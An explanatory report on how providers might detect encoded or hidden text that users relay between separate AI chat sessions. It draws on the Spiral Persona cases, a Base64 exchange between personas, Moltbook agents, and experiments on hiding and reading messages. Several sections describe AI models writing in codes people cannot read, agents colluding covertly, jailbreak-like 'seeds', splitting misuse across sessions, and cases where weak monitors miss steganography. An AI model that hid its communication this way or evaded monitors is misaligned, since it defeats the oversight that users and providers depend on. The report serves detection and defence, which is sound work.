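# Detecting encoded text that users carry between separate AI sessions

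## What it means to carry encoded text between AI sessions

People who use AI chatbots often copy text from one conversation into another. Usually the text is plain, such as a draft, a program or a summary. In some recorded cases it was encoded, and the user probably could not understand what the two models were writing to each other. Companies that run chatbots may want to detect such encoded text, or may have to decide to leave it alone. Researchers have hardly tested how to detect it when users carry it between sessions, so most of the useful evidence comes from related problems, such as hidden messages between software agents that exchange text directly.

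In this report, a session is one conversation with a model. An instance is the model as it runs in that session, and two instances may be the same model or different ones. The provider is the company that runs the model and can see its sessions. A relay occurs when a person copies text from one session into another. That person is the carrier, whether or not they can read the text.

### One relay, step by step

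Suppose a user has spent weeks with a persona, a stable character with its own name, style and stated aims that a model plays. In session A, the user asks the persona to greet another AI, and the model produces a short block of characters, "SGk=", between two decorative lines. The lines may be there to show the user which part to copy. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay whose writer looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, gives this as a partial explanation for the elaborate openings and sign-offs in such messages.

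The user copies the block, opens session B and pastes it in. Session B receives it as ordinary user input, and nothing in the characters proves that a model wrote them. The model in session B decodes the block as "Hi" and replies in the same code. The user then copies that reply back into session A. The exchange can continue for as long as the user is willing to copy, switch windows and paste at every turn.

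Some relays have two carriers, each with their own session. Each carrier posts their session's output in a forum thread, where the other collects it. This seems to have happened in the Base64 conversation that the essay records.

*Position* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) is the closest research treatment. It uses the term "implicit memory" for information that a model places in its output and recovers when that output comes back as input. A different user may bring the text back, and a different model may receive it. Salem and colleagues also point out that the returning text is often partial, out of date or rewritten. Rewriting affects detection because a paraphrase destroys a Base64 block but may preserve a message hidden in a paragraph's meaning. An instance that receives an old copy also cannot tell whether someone deleted a missing item or had not yet added it, so a relay can reliably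 add information but cannot reliably remove it.

### Why session B starts blank

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model as a function that takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer. The model's parameters do not change between calls, so information from the first call can affect the second only if it appears in the new prompt *p′*. Chatbots seem to remember the previous turn because the software around the model includes the earlier conversation in each new prompt. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers building on Claude normally send the full conversation history with every request. A beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

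A language model is stateless, but a product built on it may not be. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places where information can be held: the weights, which stay fixed during use; the context, which is the text in the current prompt; and external storage, such as logs and user profiles, from which the product can add selected items to a prompt. Two sessions of the same model share weights, but information from one conversation reaches the other only if the product retrieves it from storage or a person carries it over.

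Memory features use that storage. OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024. From June 2025, free users also began to get replies that drew on their recent conversations, according to an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can now use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, though it does not retain every detail or search past chats for every reply. Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans and saves individual topics as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations.

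Memory features make evidence from a single account ambiguous. If a persona's name or a favourite symbol appears in two sessions, the user may have pasted it, or the memory feature may have supplied it. An exact block of several hundred coded characters is better evidence of copying, because memory features mostly keep selected facts, although a search of old chats could also retrieve the block. There is much less ambiguity between accounts. OpenAI ties memories to the individual account, even for colleagues in one business workspace, so if a coded block moves from one account to another, a person almost certainly helped move it.

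### Four ways to write what an onlooker cannot read

An **encoding** is a public rule for rewriting text in other characters, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Base64 is the common one. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) defines a standard that splits every three bytes (24 bits) of data into four six-bit pieces and replaces each piece with a character from a 64-character table (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, "+" and "/", in that order). Four characters replace every three bytes, so the text grows by about a third.

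"Hi" has only two bytes, which brings in the rule for leftovers:

1. In the usual computer alphabet, H is number 72, or 01001000 in binary, and i is number 105, or 01101001.
2. Joined, they make sixteen bits: 0100100001101001.
3. Cut into sixes, they give 010010, 000110 and a remainder of 1001. Two zeros fill the remainder out to 100100.
4. As numbers, the pieces are 18, 6 and 36. The table gives S for 18, G for 6 and k for 36.
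5. One "=" fills the empty fourth place. The result is "SGk=".

No secret enters at any step. Josefsson warns that the method hides information from the eye but gives it no "computational confidentiality".

**Encryption**, unlike encoding, depends on a secret. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as changing plaintext into ciphertext with an algorithm and a key. Suppose two people share the random key 1101011000111011 and flip each bit of "Hi" wherever the key has a 1. They get 1001111001010010. To send those bits through a chat window, they would probably convert them to Base64, which gives "nlI=". This looks similar to "SGk=", the Base64 form of the unencrypted "Hi", to a program that checks character patterns. Anyone can decode "SGk=" to "Hi", but "nlI=" decodes to two bytes that are meaningless without the key.

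NIST defines **steganography** as communication that "hides the existence of the communication". Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, includes several zero-width characters that don't appear on screen. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes a scheme in which a zero-width space stands for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1. Sixteen of these characters, inserted into "See you at noon", could encode "Hi" without changing how the sentence looks. A hex editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, reveals them immediately. Text can also encode a message in the choice of ordinary words, which is harder to detect and, as Salem and colleagues note, harder for a model to do reliably.

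**Loose symbolic writing** has no fixed rule. One message in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* contains a line with a chain, a cross and an SOS sign, then an arrow, then a thread and a needle. ChatGPT 5 interpreted the line as the breaking of chains of distress, which allows quiet repair. The Chinese model Kimi-K2 interpreted it as small-scale handiwork that mends people when big systems fail them. These readings overlap, so the line conveys some meaning, but it has no correct decoding. A detector can recognise this style of writing but will have to guess what it means.

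### What the carrier knows

Some users know what they are carrying between sessions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message meant to preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user then pasted the message into multiple conversations, revising it as they went. The quoted excerpt is in plain English.

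Other carriers know that the text is encoded but do not read it. The participants in the 2025 Base64 exchange presumably belong in this group. Free Base64 decoders are widely available, so many of these carriers could find out what they are passing on, but they either do not know how or do not try. Similar confusion occurs in innocent, everyday situations, such as Josefsson's example of a user who shares a technical log to get help and reveals her password because she thinks the encoded string in it is protected.

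Finally, a carrier may not know that the text contains anything hidden. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) discusses teachers who put invisible text into an assignment brief. The text uses a disused block of Unicode that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters. Almost no font displays this block, but several leading models can read it and follow instructions written in it. A student who pastes the brief into a chatbot also pastes the hidden text. This case involves only one session, and a teacher wrote the hidden text, but the student is as unaware of it as a user who moves a paragraph in which a model has hidden something.

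All these people can carry the same encoded text. The rest of the conversation can help distinguish them, for example by showing whether the user asks what the text means, but it often isn't enough to tell which kind of user is carrying it.

### What a provider can see

The answer depends on where the two sessions run. The table assumes that the provider still holds the text of its own sessions.

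| Where the sessions run | What the provider can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one account | The block as output in A and as input in B, with times | What the carrier understood |
| On two accounts at one provider | The same two texts, under different accounts | Whether one person holds both accounts, unless other records link them |
| One at another provider | Its own session in full, including replies that the carrier pastes back | The other session's instructions and any text that never comes back |
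| One on a privately run model | Its own session in full, including pasted replies | The same as with another provider, and no second company holds a record |

In a two-way relay, the user carries each reply back, so a provider that hosts only one of the sessions still receives most of the exchange, with its own model's messages as output and the other side's as input. It cannot confirm that the other side is a model. In a one-way relay, the provider sees little more than a block of encoded text leaving or arriving.

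A privately run model also lacks the provider's filters. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose official app uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt or overwrite some politically sensitive answers. The weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run the model without those filters. Independent groups have also retrained the model to remove refusals.

A provider may store a chat that its model does not remember. Claude's incognito chats stay out of its memory and the user's history, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Anthropic also lists its developer interface as eligible for zero data retention, with some models excluded. If a customer has such an arrangement, there may be no stored session to compare with others.

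### Reasons for concern, and ordinary reasons

Harm to the user who carries the text has the most evidence. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Because the study included only people who reported harm, these figures cannot show how common such harm is. The findings support treating persona-carrying as a possible sign of trouble, but they do not show whether encoding makes anything worse, because the study did not examine encoded text.

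A user can also split misuse across sessions by asking for a harmless-looking piece of forbidden help in each one and carrying the intermediate results between them in coded blocks. A safety filter that checks one session at a time can judge only the piece in that session. Splitting works in plain text too, but encoding helps hide the content from filters that look for particular words and from human reviewers who skim.

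Models could also use encoded text to coordinate in ways that people cannot read. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes agents that together rig a procurement auction while each looks honest on its own. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), company policies and regulations assume that people can read what agents write to each other, and hidden messages break that assumption. The survey describes the capacity for a hidden message as proportional to *n* · *H*(*X*), where *n* is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models write in) and *H*(*X*) measures how unpredictable each token is, typically several bits. At three bits a token, a reply of 300 tokens could hold at most about 900 bits, or some 110 characters. Both papers concern agents that message each other directly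 and fast. A user pasting text between sessions is slower, which makes this a poor channel for anything urgent, but it still works well for passing on a persona or a plan.

However, encoded text and copying between AI sessions both have many harmless uses. Base64 was created so that people could send other kinds of data through systems built to carry text, such as email. Developers can use it to send images to Claude. Copying text from one AI to another is also normal, and providers encourage it. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* both tell users to paste a prompt into their old chatbot, copy the answer and paste it into the new one. Carrying encoded text between sessions can be innocent too, as when a programmer has one session write a configuration file containing a Base64 string and asks another session why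 the file fails.

### Measuring a detector

Any detector has to pick the worrying cases out of that traffic. An encoding detector is a program that checks a single message for encoded text, and a cross-session classifier is one that judges several sessions together. The same four measures describe both:

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the detector flags.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
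- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real.
- **The base rate** is the share of all traffic that is really of the kind sought.

Suppose 50 messages in a test set of 250 contain encoded text, a base rate of 20%. A detector that flags 45 of those 50 and 20 of the other 200 has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and a precision of 45 out of 65, or 69%. The base rate is likely to be far lower in live traffic, where nearly all the messages the same detector flags could be false positives.

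Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff. Moore and colleagues had a model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted each of their categories. They set the cutoff at seven for most categories and at nine for those that concerned harm. They accepted that the higher cutoff would miss more real cases so that the ones they counted would more often be right.

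## Start from the recorded cases

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, contains the Base64 conversation. It still seems to be the fullest public record of people carrying messages between personas, so its strengths and gaps matter to anyone building a detector.

Lopez wanted to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become deluded. She searched Reddit and a few other sites without help from AI, in case a model sabotaged the results. She found some cases of psychosis, but far more often she found people posting on behalf of a persona that claimed to be awake, wrote constantly about spirals and recursion, and encouraged its user to help create more personas like it. She called these "Spiral Personas".

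Lopez told readers who asked for numbers that she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit. She guessed that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all, but said she was not at all confident of that. The 115 are cases of personas, and some of the users held no delusions. She did not count relays or encoded messages, so her survey does not give a base rate for either.

### April to August 2025

Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few after that, and then a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all of them began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024. Other models could continue a persona that a user brought to them, but they rarely started one. One user, however, seemed to have used only the Chinese model DeepSeek.

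GPT-4o leads partly because it was so widely used. Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most ChatGPT cases even if it were no more prone to them than other ChatGPT models. The timing is more informative, because the model had been out for almost a year before cases rose. Many people blamed the 28 April release, which was notorious for flattering users, but Lopez thinks a 27 March update fits the dates better. Users credited the 10 April update, which let ChatGPT draw on past chats, but that also came slightly too late.

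In May, users introduced their personas on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that the model had written. By June, many pairs of user and persona had a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a collection of prompts for strangers to try. Lopez later estimated that about 30% of pairs had one, in *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 article for CivAI, an AI education non-profit. In June and July, some users stopped writing anything of their own, and pairs of personas held long conversations in the comments. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Lopez warns that the timing of these stages varied a lot and that they did not always come in this order.

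OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested (Fortune, 2026). About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting about spirals. This fits her view that GPT-4o was driving the behaviour, although some users may have lost interest or continued in private.

### Seeds and spores

A "seed" is a short prompt that calls up a Spiral Persona in a fresh session. Someone who pastes a stranger's seed gets a persona of the same general type as the stranger's. A "spore" is a stored description of one particular persona, which users paste into a new session or another model, hoping to bring back the same character with its name, history and manner.

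Most of the seeds Lopez saw were mild jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its usual limits) surrounded by odd pseudocode. She tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Spores mostly served the user's own purposes, and people shared guides detailed enough for non-technical users to make them. Some users tried to hide seeds and spores inside other text, but Lopez could not tell how well this worked. She also thought short strings of symbols served as miniature spores, though different models' interpretations of her sample symbol message matched only loosely.

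One commenter on the essay described having done this themselves. From April to June 2025, they fed transcripts from one model to the next, then asked the AI to condense itself into a "personality sigil" that would use fewer tokens than a full transcript. Pasting the sigil into a new chat brought the persona back on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to drop the character. Other readers recognised the account as describing a manic episode, so the details may not be reliable, but a block of symbols that looks secretive may only be an attempt to save space.

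An encoding detector would miss most of this traffic, because seeds and spores are usually written in readable language. Copies of a public seed will also turn up in the accounts of people who have never been in contact, so a match between two accounts may mean only that both users read the same post.

### The Base64 conversation

Two personas were conversing in readable text through their users when they exchanged pseudocode for a Base64 encoding function. The rest of the conversation was in Base64. The models probably knew the encoding already, so the pseudocode probably served more to propose the switch than to teach the encoding. It was also a plain-text clue, left just before the readable text stopped.

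Lopez decoded the messages and concluded that the models had encoded and decoded the text themselves, without running a program, because some passages were corrupt and the spelling had become much worse. The spelling is the stronger clue because a program converts text to Base64 exactly, so correct spelling stays correct. A model writing out the characters itself can make mistakes. If it writes "SGg=" instead of "SGk=", for example, "Hi" becomes "Hh". But corruption can also occur when a user misses a few characters while copying or a decoder uses the wrong character table. In the published excerpts, several lines begin with a euro sign where a bullet point would make sense, which could be a model's mistake or a decoding fault.

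The early messages set out a doctrine of "Engaged Nonviolence". It called for preserving life, protecting children and safeguarding "memory", which Lopez takes to mean the spores that define a persona. Either side could refuse or break off at any time. The doctrine listed escalating responses, from observing to cutting contact, and prohibited lethal force. The conditions for acting included danger to a child, an attempt to erase a memory, withholding food or medicine to control people, and irreversible environmental damage. The doctrine also called for a human-readable record of changes.

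A later message contained a plan for publicity through three short posts a day on X, one round of Reddit comments a day and two posts a week on Medium, with pictures of a boy and a drone. Each caption would carry a one-line "anchor", which Lopez believes is a seed. Recruits would have titles such as "Glyph Seeder" and "Continuity Scribe". Their first task was to paste the anchor into several AI systems and report what happened.

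Lopez presumed, but did not establish, that the users no longer knew what the messages said. The publicity plan gives some reason to doubt this, because only a person could open an X account or paste an anchor into another chatbot. The plan had no effect unless a persona later repeated it in plain language or a user read it, in which case the conversation was not hidden from the people involved. The pseudocode had already shown which encoding was used. Lopez reports no sign that anyone followed the schedule.

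Lopez's evidence consists of public posts. A provider's logs could show what the posts cannot, such as whether a user had asked for a code that humans can't read, what standing instructions the model had, and how many replies the user threw away before posting one. Lopez acknowledged in the comments that in most cases there was no way to tell how much prompting lay behind a persona, and she agreed that interviews with users would help. Her sample also favours people who like to post, and she would not have seen a relay that someone kept between two windows on their own screen.

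Private logs contain some of the same themes, so people don't talk about awakening only to perform for Reddit. The case summaries by Moore and colleagues include a user who began with mental health problems and later gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, "emergence" and superintelligence. The Base64 conversation has no comparable support, and is still a single case with one published interpretation.

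### Friend, parasite or foe

Lopez offered three ways to understand the personas and did not treat them as mutually exclusive. If they are **friends**, they want what they say they want, mainly company, rights and some continuity after a chat ends, and relays would let them talk to others of their kind. If they are **parasites**, they spread by feeding a user's false beliefs. Some may do this deliberately, but it could also happen without any intention, because personas that get people to copy them become more common. If they are **foes**, they are preparing for a takeover by a more capable successor, and the coded messages are practice at secret communication.

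She thought the most likely explanation was unintended parasitism, through personas that were not usually malicious. Gizmodo reports that she also rejected the word "cult" when speaking to *Rolling Stone*, because the AI systems were not acting in a coordinated way. That counts against the foe reading, at least for 2025.

The most substantial objection in the comments was that Lopez had left out the users' beliefs. A commenter compared her approach to studying Christianity by treating scripture as an odd text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Anyone who believed a sentient being was trapped in a chatbot might well post strange messages to help it. On this view, users copy the text out of misguided altruism, and the text's properties explain very little of their behavior.

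Another commenter replied that how the text spreads is worth studying separately, because versions that claim sentience and ask for help will spread better whether or not the claims are true. The objector answered that people choose to spread the text, so a theory that ignores their reasons cannot predict which text will catch on. Lopez conceded that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but added that the personas had also inflated these users' sense of importance. She argued that a relationship can be parasitic even when the user's motives are good.

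A provider can detect copies of a text without knowing what anyone believes about it, but those beliefs matter when it decides whether a user carrying the text needs help.

*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 response, tries to draw conclusions from the biological comparison. It treats the copied pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore still be part of something harmful, so the gentle wording of the Base64 doctrine is weak evidence that the exchange was safe. The essay also classes Base64 conversations as transmission between AIs, and argues that once people play no part in transmission, nothing selects against harm to them. That argument fits software agents better than relays, because a relay still depends on keeping a person willing and able to paste, and stops when that person gets bored, frightened or ill.

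*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (May 2026) makes a sharper criticism. Lopez had noticed that personas in many separate chats used the word "ache" for the loss of continuity between sessions, and thought it might point to a real experience. The critic objects that the chats were never independent, because the models learned from largely the same text, users reposted one another's prompts, and later models may have trained on the results. The critic proposes asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats, to see whether they still use the word. The critic also argues that the three categories fit the cases badly, since in most of them user and persona build a flattering story together, rather than one simply deceiving the other.

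If models produce the same imagery without contact, spirals and alchemical triangles that appear in two sessions are poor evidence that anyone carried a message between them.

### The communities in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers for the time being. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous August because some paying users wanted more time to move their work to other models. Users protested again. In her March article, Lopez wrote that the phenomenon had cooled but noted that users could transfer the behaviour to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. Monitoring only one model would therefore miss some of the behaviour.

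The imagery persisted into August 2026, when *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* described communities devoted to AI sentience as converging on shared themes, with the spiral at the centre. The paper also suggests how the imagery could sustain itself. Academics invented an eye disease in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, and chatbots later described the disease to users as real. Posts about spirals could enter training data the same way, and some of the manifestos that Lopez collected were openly written to do this.

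*Persona Parasitology* predicted that by late 2026 the personas would split into distinct strains suited to different platforms and audiences, and that surface markers such as spirals would drift. The spiral's persistence is mild evidence against the predicted drift. Nobody seems to have tested whether the personas split into strains.

### Agents with no human carrier

Several cases from 2026 look similar, but software passed the messages along by itself. The best known comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site exclusively for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing private languages and encrypted channels spread widely.

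People were behind some of the most famous posts. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced two of three viral screenshots to accounts marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. Reason (2026) names the researcher as Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and says the bot urging agents to invent a language belonged to a man selling an app for AI-to-AI messages. OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy shared a post asking for spaces hidden from humans, but *MIT Technology Review* found that a person posing as a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026).

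*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate human from automated activity by timing. The agents' software wakes them on a regular cycle, typically every four hours or more, so an unprompted agent should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their average, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of six viral themes started with a clearly autonomous agent.

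Secret languages were the hardest theme to classify. Their share of posts fell from 0.75% to 0.48% after a 44-hour outage, the smallest drop of any theme, and Li rated their origin as mixed. These percentages are best treated as rough, because the outage is the study's main check on its method and Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li argues that human-run accounts came back first, but then explains a burst of regular posting by saying that automated agents resumed before their operators did. Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, later found 59 Moltbook posts that proposed languages for avoiding oversight, but could not say how spontaneous they were.

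Moltbook therefore provides little evidence about whether chatbot users will carry coded text. But people there passed off their own writing as a machine's, which is a reason for caution about authorship in Lopez's Reddit threads, where someone could have done the same. Li's timing test would not help with a relay, because a person sends every message and the intervals are irregular whoever wrote the text.

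*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly, through a controlled experiment, that ideas can travel without a carrier. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by direct message. They counted another agent as converted only if it advocated the belief in its own memory file. Benign beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread.

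The agents' memory files work roughly like spores, except that software reloads them instead of a person pasting them in. The experiment used only ordinary language, so it does not show that encoding helps an idea spread. The researchers used a model to rewrite the starting prompts over many rounds and kept those that spread best. Words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" kept appearing, largely regardless of the belief being spread. This bears on Lopez's cases because no Reddit user had carried the words from one prompt to another, although the models may have picked them up from spiral posts in their training data.

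Agents can also drift into language that people can't follow. In September 2026 the start-up Emergence reported that agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models had developed shorthand and given words new meanings, and that up to half of their messages had become unintelligible to humans (Euronews, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says*, 2026). In February, Kahn had argued that when Moltbook's agents talked of private channels, they were probably imitating science fiction and people on Reddit. He reasoned that they had finished training, unlike two Facebook chatbots that developed a shorthand in 2017 while training to negotiate with each other. The Emergence result complicates his argument because it suggests that a long shared conversation may be enough to produce slang without further training.

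Unintelligible slang is not necessarily an attempt to hide anything, since colleagues who work closely together also develop shorthand. It would probably be hard to carry between sessions, because its meaning depends on the conversation in which it arose. A new session can decode Base64 immediately, but for it to understand a message in slang, the user would have to paste in much of the earlier conversation too.

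## Check what a receiving model can read

Pasting coded text into session B has no effect unless the model there recovers something from it. Researchers usually test this by having one session encode a known message and asking a fresh session to read it. The results depend heavily on the kind of code. Current models read short Base64 messages almost without error, but they recover little more than a list of topics from a message in symbols.

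### Symbols

In a small test described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez asked several models to translate one message written in emoji, alchemical signs and mathematical symbols, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 wrote full translations, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a gist.

Lopez combined what the readings shared into one summary, which kept very little of the detail. Only three of its thirteen parts are complete statements: nothing should bind the mind and heart, nothing should confine thought, and the void is not an experiment. The rest mostly name a topic, as in "something about silence and energy". One line of the message equates an X-ray and a cyclone with tools and a hug. Gemini read it as saying that building together needs both structural insight and creative chaos, while Kimi-K2 read it as advice to combine diagnostic tools with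 care for the people affected. If the line was an instruction, at least one of these models would have followed it incorrectly.

The readings could overlap without a secret code. Lopez thought the message used the emoji that best fitted each idea, with mathematical symbols as a rough grammar. Most people would also connect a compass with finding one's way and a chain with restraint. The models learned these associations from much the same text, so they might partly agree even about a random string of emoji. Lopez had no original to check the translations against, so a stricter test would start from a plain sentence and include a shuffled copy of the symbols. If the models agreed just as well about the shuffled copy, the order of the symbols would convey very little meaning.

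Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning in the message, and denied it again when Lopez retried. She thought one of the denials showed that the model had understood more than it admitted. A model can decline to translate text it can read, so a denial is weak evidence that the receiver understood nothing.

### Base64

Base64 has a correct answer, so accuracy is easier to measure. Base64Bench, a benchmark from 2025, asked models to encode and decode text without running any code and with little or no written reasoning. The samples ranged from "Hello World" and ordinary paragraphs to imitation security keys and long strings of random characters. The benchmark scored each answer as

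1 − *d* / *L*

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the answer into the correct text, and *L* is the length of the longer of the two. A model that decodes "SGk=" as "Hh" instead of "Hi" needs one change in two characters and scores 0.5.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, and could handle random strings of medium length. Short, familiar text was easiest, and long random strings were hardest. In the example that prompted the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro encoded a made-up record almost perfectly, but got so many characters wrong in a long random key that the key was unusable.

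Those models are now more than a year old. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones on texts that contained a literal Base64 string. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 of 87 messages, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. Each model also recovered 53 to 55 of 56 messages in hexadecimal, another public encoding, which writes each byte as two characters.

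This test was easier than Base64Bench in some ways. The models knew which encoding to expect and could reason before answering, and no message was longer than 20 characters (28 in Base64). The results therefore don't show how well these models would read blocks as long as the ones in Lopez's Reddit thread. Length matters much less if the session lets the model run code, because a program can do the decoding.

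A model can often read damaged text that a standard decoder can't, but it does so by guessing and may guess wrong. In Base64, "See you at noon" becomes "U2VlIHlvdSBhdCBub29u". If a carrier misses the second character while copying, every later character moves up one place, and a standard decoder returns "QYH" followed by gibberish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated most of a corrupted persona manifesto in Base64, but it turned the damaged name "CTENIDAE", a family of spiders, into "CANDIDATE".

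Tailor and colleagues measured this kind of guessing by changing a single character in messages that a model had already hidden and recovered. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the changed one in four. When "media molds us" became "meeia molds us", for example, it answered with the correct spelling. It returned the changed message when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", perhaps because "case" is also a real word. When the researchers replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text but correcting what looked like errors.

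An investigator should therefore decode a block with a program where possible and treat a model's decoding as a paraphrase. The two outputs are most likely to differ on unusual names and random keys, where a model cannot correct a decoding error by guessing a familiar word.

### Reasoning in code is harder

A model that can read a code may still be unable to reason in it. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, asked models to work on a hidden task while appearing to answer an innocent question. In 83 attempts at maths and arithmetic, none of five models both solved the problem and hid its working correctly. On a simple counting task, the best of 28 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92% of the numbers right when it had four digits to hide, but only 19% when it had 26.

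Newer models may do better. If the difference persists, a relay could carry a finished plan in code, but the model that worked out the plan would probably have needed to reason in readable language. A provider that can see that reasoning would then be more likely to find the plan there than in the coded message.

### Messages hidden in drawings

The models in Tailor and colleagues' study had an encoding rule to follow. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (October 2026), Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 without one, which is closer to a relay between two sessions with no prior agreement. They gave the model 50 short messages and told it to hide each one in a drawing, using any method. A new session of the same model then saw only the finished picture, without the code that produced it, and had to say whether it contained a message and what the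 message was.

*Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the new session recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. The difference of five could easily be chance. Astra's score means that a model other than the one that made the drawings, even one from a different company, can read them.

The readers probably did well because Fable's choices were predictable. It always turned each letter into a separate visual element. Of the 50 drawings, 33 used the sizes of similar objects in a row to stand for letters, and 23 were night skylines. Astra tended to use other methods when it hid text, so a provider would have to learn each model's usual methods separately.

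Fable hid these messages because the researchers told it to, so the study is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. The researchers also told the readers to look for a message and let them run Python code to examine the picture, help that an ordinary receiving session might lack. Dellinger reports that a user on X needed quite leading prompts to get either model to find the message in one of the published drawings. In a real relay, the carrier might have to tell the receiving model that the picture contains something, and the provider would be able to see that prompt.

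All 50 drawings contained a message, so the study gives no false positive rate for innocent pictures.

### What a monitoring model can guess

If two sessions have agreed on nothing, the receiving model has no advantage over a monitor, because both see the same text or picture and neither has a key. A monitor should therefore be able to guess any scheme that a fresh session can guess, provided it runs an equally capable model, has the same tools and is told to look. Schemes are even easier to detect when a model has predictable habits. A monitor checking only for the kind of scheme Fable used most often would have been looking for the right kind in two-thirds of the drawings, although a new model or a different prompt could change the habit.

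A weak monitor may still miss messages that a strong receiver can read. Tailor and colleagues also had models hide messages in ordinary answers to everyday questions. The instructions named an encoding but did not always say how to work the encoded characters into normal prose. In 158 of the texts, almost all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the message could be recovered from a pattern in ordinary words. Gemini recovered 157 of these messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A provider using Haiku as a cheap monitor for Gemini's output would have missed nearly all of them.

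Monitors built for safety can be even weaker. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that two small open models designed to block harmful prompts stopped at most 2 in 100 of those written in genuine ciphers. It's unclear whether the models failed to read the prompts or read them and let them through.

A checking program with a fixed list of schemes can miss messages that a model can read. The program that Tailor and colleagues used was given each intended message, yet it could not find the message in 946 of the 4,821 texts from which a model had recovered it. Some of these texts may have been imperfect encodings that the model repaired by guessing. In another 168 texts, the program found the message but the receiving model did not. A provider therefore cannot conclude that a text was harmless just because the model in session B failed to respond to it.

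Agreeing on a scheme beforehand can give the receiver a large advantage. Tailor and colleagues tested how well models read hidden messages in 72 texts, with and without instructions for finding the hidden characters. With the instructions, Claude Haiku recovered 57 messages instead of 5, and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 30 instead of 16. A monitor that sees only the message lacks such instructions, as the uninstructed models did. Researchers have tried to measure this disadvantage as the "steganographic gap".

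But a session that starts blank has no memory of any earlier agreement, so any rule that session B needs normally has to be in its prompt, as the pseudocode was in the Base64 conversation. A monitor that reads the whole prompt may therefore find the rule even when it couldn't have inferred it from the coded message. This doesn't help if the provider hosts neither of the sessions that use the rule, or if the carrier encodes and decodes the text with a separate program.

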